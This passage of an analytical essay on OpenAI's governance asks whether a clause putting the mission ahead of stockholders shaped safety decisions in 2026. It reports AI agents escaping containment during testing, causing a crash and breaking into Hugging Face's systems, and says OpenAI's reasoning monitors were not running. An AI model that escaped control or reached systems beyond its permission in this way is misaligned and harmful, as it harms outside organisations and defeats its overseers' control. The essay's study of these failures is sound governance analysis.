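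The restart on 7 July looks worse. After a crash that the agents caused, three days is a short time to find out what they had been doing. A launch schedule may have influenced the decision, but no published document mentions revenue. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that the tests existed to measure how dangerous the models were, so a long halt would have left OpenAI knowing less about them. OpenAI could have made the same decision by underestimating the danger or by ignoring it for money. It has also acknowledged that the systems that monitor its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. That could have been an oversight, or a choice to save computing power, which would be the sort of choice the clause is about.

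Whatever the motive, the incident shows a limit of the clause. Directors can keep profit out of their own reasoning while the company's staff treat containment failures as routine engineering problems. A board that took the duty seriously would want rules on which incidents staff must report upwards. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Group had such rules. It has said that its investigation will be overseen by the SSC, which is the right body for the task but will be acting only after the incident.

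### The slowdown in August and the release of Astra

OpenAI's response is the best evidence that safety can override its schedule. On 18 August it announced that it was requiring its strictest security for work on Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It said many training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

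The August 2026 pause cost OpenAI money, although the company moved much of the freed computing power to other kinds of model. The pause therefore counts against the simplest version of amoral drift, in which a company always chooses profit. It does not show that the clause had any effect, because directors who cared only about stockholders would also have had good reason to slow down. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, the press was hostile, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in could have cost far more than the delay. Better evidence would be a case where OpenAI chose caution even though it was bad for stockholders in the long run, and this was probably not one.

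The release that followed is more troubling. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, does not set out safeguards for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model got there. OpenAI also committed in the framework to review it at least once a year. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would update the framework. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity with the update still outstanding. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released the model by 9 September, when Christiano joined the SSC, that the SSC had the final say on such releases, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

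OpenAI listed protections for Astra, including isolated testing, restricted access to networks and tools, and extra monitoring. These may have been good protections, but OpenAI chose them while the model was waiting to launch. A standard written a year earlier would have been much harder for revenue concerns to influence, since nobody could have known which release it would delay. Writing the standard first is one of the few ways the Group's directors can show that they consider only the mission.

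Not For Private Gain also repeats a report that Astra uses a technique that makes it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is right, the choice to use that technique was clearly the kind of decision the clause governs. The directors could have considered how a more capable model would benefit people, and even how lower running costs would affect access to it, but they could not have counted the savings as a gain for stockholders.

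Money may have influenced OpenAI's written commitments too. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had broken OpenAI's safety commitments and possibly California's new AI safety law. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May partly to comply with that law, omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. It also provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older framework has third parties test models and safeguards.

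OpenAI can therefore fall short of the stricter document while complying with the one that carries fines. Lawyers for any company would recommend this arrangement. But deciding which safety promises the state can enforce is arguably a safety issue, and avoiding fines is a pecuniary interest of stockholders. A director who approved the narrower document to limit the Group's exposure to fines would have violated the clause. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board discussed this question.

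Other laboratories offer a rough comparison, because none of them is known to have a clause like this. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems in 2026. OpenAI's record does not look better than theirs, and Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious of the three. One summer's events are too little evidence to judge a rule about directors' duties, but they fit Fried and Reiter's warning that restraint at one or two companies does little good while their rivals rush ahead.

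### The attorneys general's conditions

Not For Private Gain rated the Group and the Foundation on 20 conditions in early September 2026. It found them compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because outsiders could not check. The table lists the conditions most relevant to safety decisions, with any known later developments.

| Condition | Rating in September 2026 | Evidence |
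|---|---|---|
| The certificate contains the precedence clause | Potentially noncompliant | The clause is there, and the rating rests on the year's incidents |
| The SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for overseeing the Group, and no chief executive |
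| Most of the Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman is an employee, but six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Christiano joined on 9 September |
| The Group publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | None by early September, with the first due around the end of October |

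The rating on the clause is too harsh a reading of the condition. OpenAI represented that the certificate would contain the clause, and it does. The rating is also too confident about the cause of the bad outcomes. The campaigners cite those outcomes as evidence that the directors disobeyed the clause, but a board can make a terrible decision for the right reasons. It would have been fairer to call compliance unknown.

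The independence rating also depends on which test is used. The memorandum lets the Group's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director, so the board has probably met the condition formally. Directors still have substantial ties, however. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the year since the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman and Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, and D'Angelo was on the SSC in November 2025. The clause excludes "any other interest" as well as stockholders' returns, so it also excludes money that a director makes through a supplier.

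Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move, since it came while OpenAI was being criticized over Hugging Face. The timing does look defensive, but a company that wanted a quiet director would probably not have picked Christiano, who said on the day he joined that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation's 11 directors now include two, Christiano and Kolter, who do not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, where directors must weigh stockholders' returns.

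Christiano's arrival cannot show what the Group's directors consider, because he is not one of them. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is sensible advice about safety, but the clause governs the directors' reasons, which are almost impossible to assess that way.

The yearly report could help because the memorandum requires it to be fully public, whereas Delaware law requires a PBC only to send a statement to its stockholders. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to disclose when the SSC has used its powers, how the committee learned of the incidents and how directors on both boards handle their conflicting duties. However, the memorandum requires the report to cover only progress towards the mission, and OpenAI could meet that requirement by describing its grants and free products. Even a frank report would be the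 directors' own account of their reasons, written after the decisions.

### California's lawsuit

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, had already asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum were providing independent oversight, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. In September his office announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and on 16 November it sued the Foundation and the Group.

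The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It describes the attack as the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

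The accusation about growth is close to what the clause forbids, but the suit does not appear to depend on the clause. Its cover lists California's unfair competition law and public nuisance as the legal grounds, and its introduction mentions neither the certificate nor the memorandum. It treats the Foundation and the Group, which the Foundation oversees, as a single "OpenAI".

There are good reasons for that choice. The certificate imposes the duty on the Group's directors under Delaware law, and California's attorney general is not a stockholder. The memorandum would have been easier for him to use, since he signed it and the same San Francisco court hears disputes about it. But a case about the clause would require proof of what the directors were thinking, while nuisance and deception can be proved from what the company did and told the public.

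Even so, this was the most serious safety failure since the restructuring, and the official who had secured the clause a year earlier led with claims that would have been available without it. This partly supports Weiss's view that regulators should look past the formal features of such structures. It is not conclusive, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law and the memorandum reserves the attorney general's other rights, so both documents could still come into the case.

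The complaint also quotes a sentence from Christiano's statement on the risk of losing control of AI, presenting it as the view of current and former OpenAI employees. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and now sits on the SSC, so California is using his words against the organisation he oversees.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. They may well catch the next containment failure earlier, but their work does not cover how directors reach their decisions. The lawsuit might reveal more about those decisions if it survives long enough for California to obtain internal documents. The state could then ask for whatever the Group's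 board and the SSC received between 12 May and 16 July, and for any message that weighed the cost of stopping the tests against the risk of continuing.
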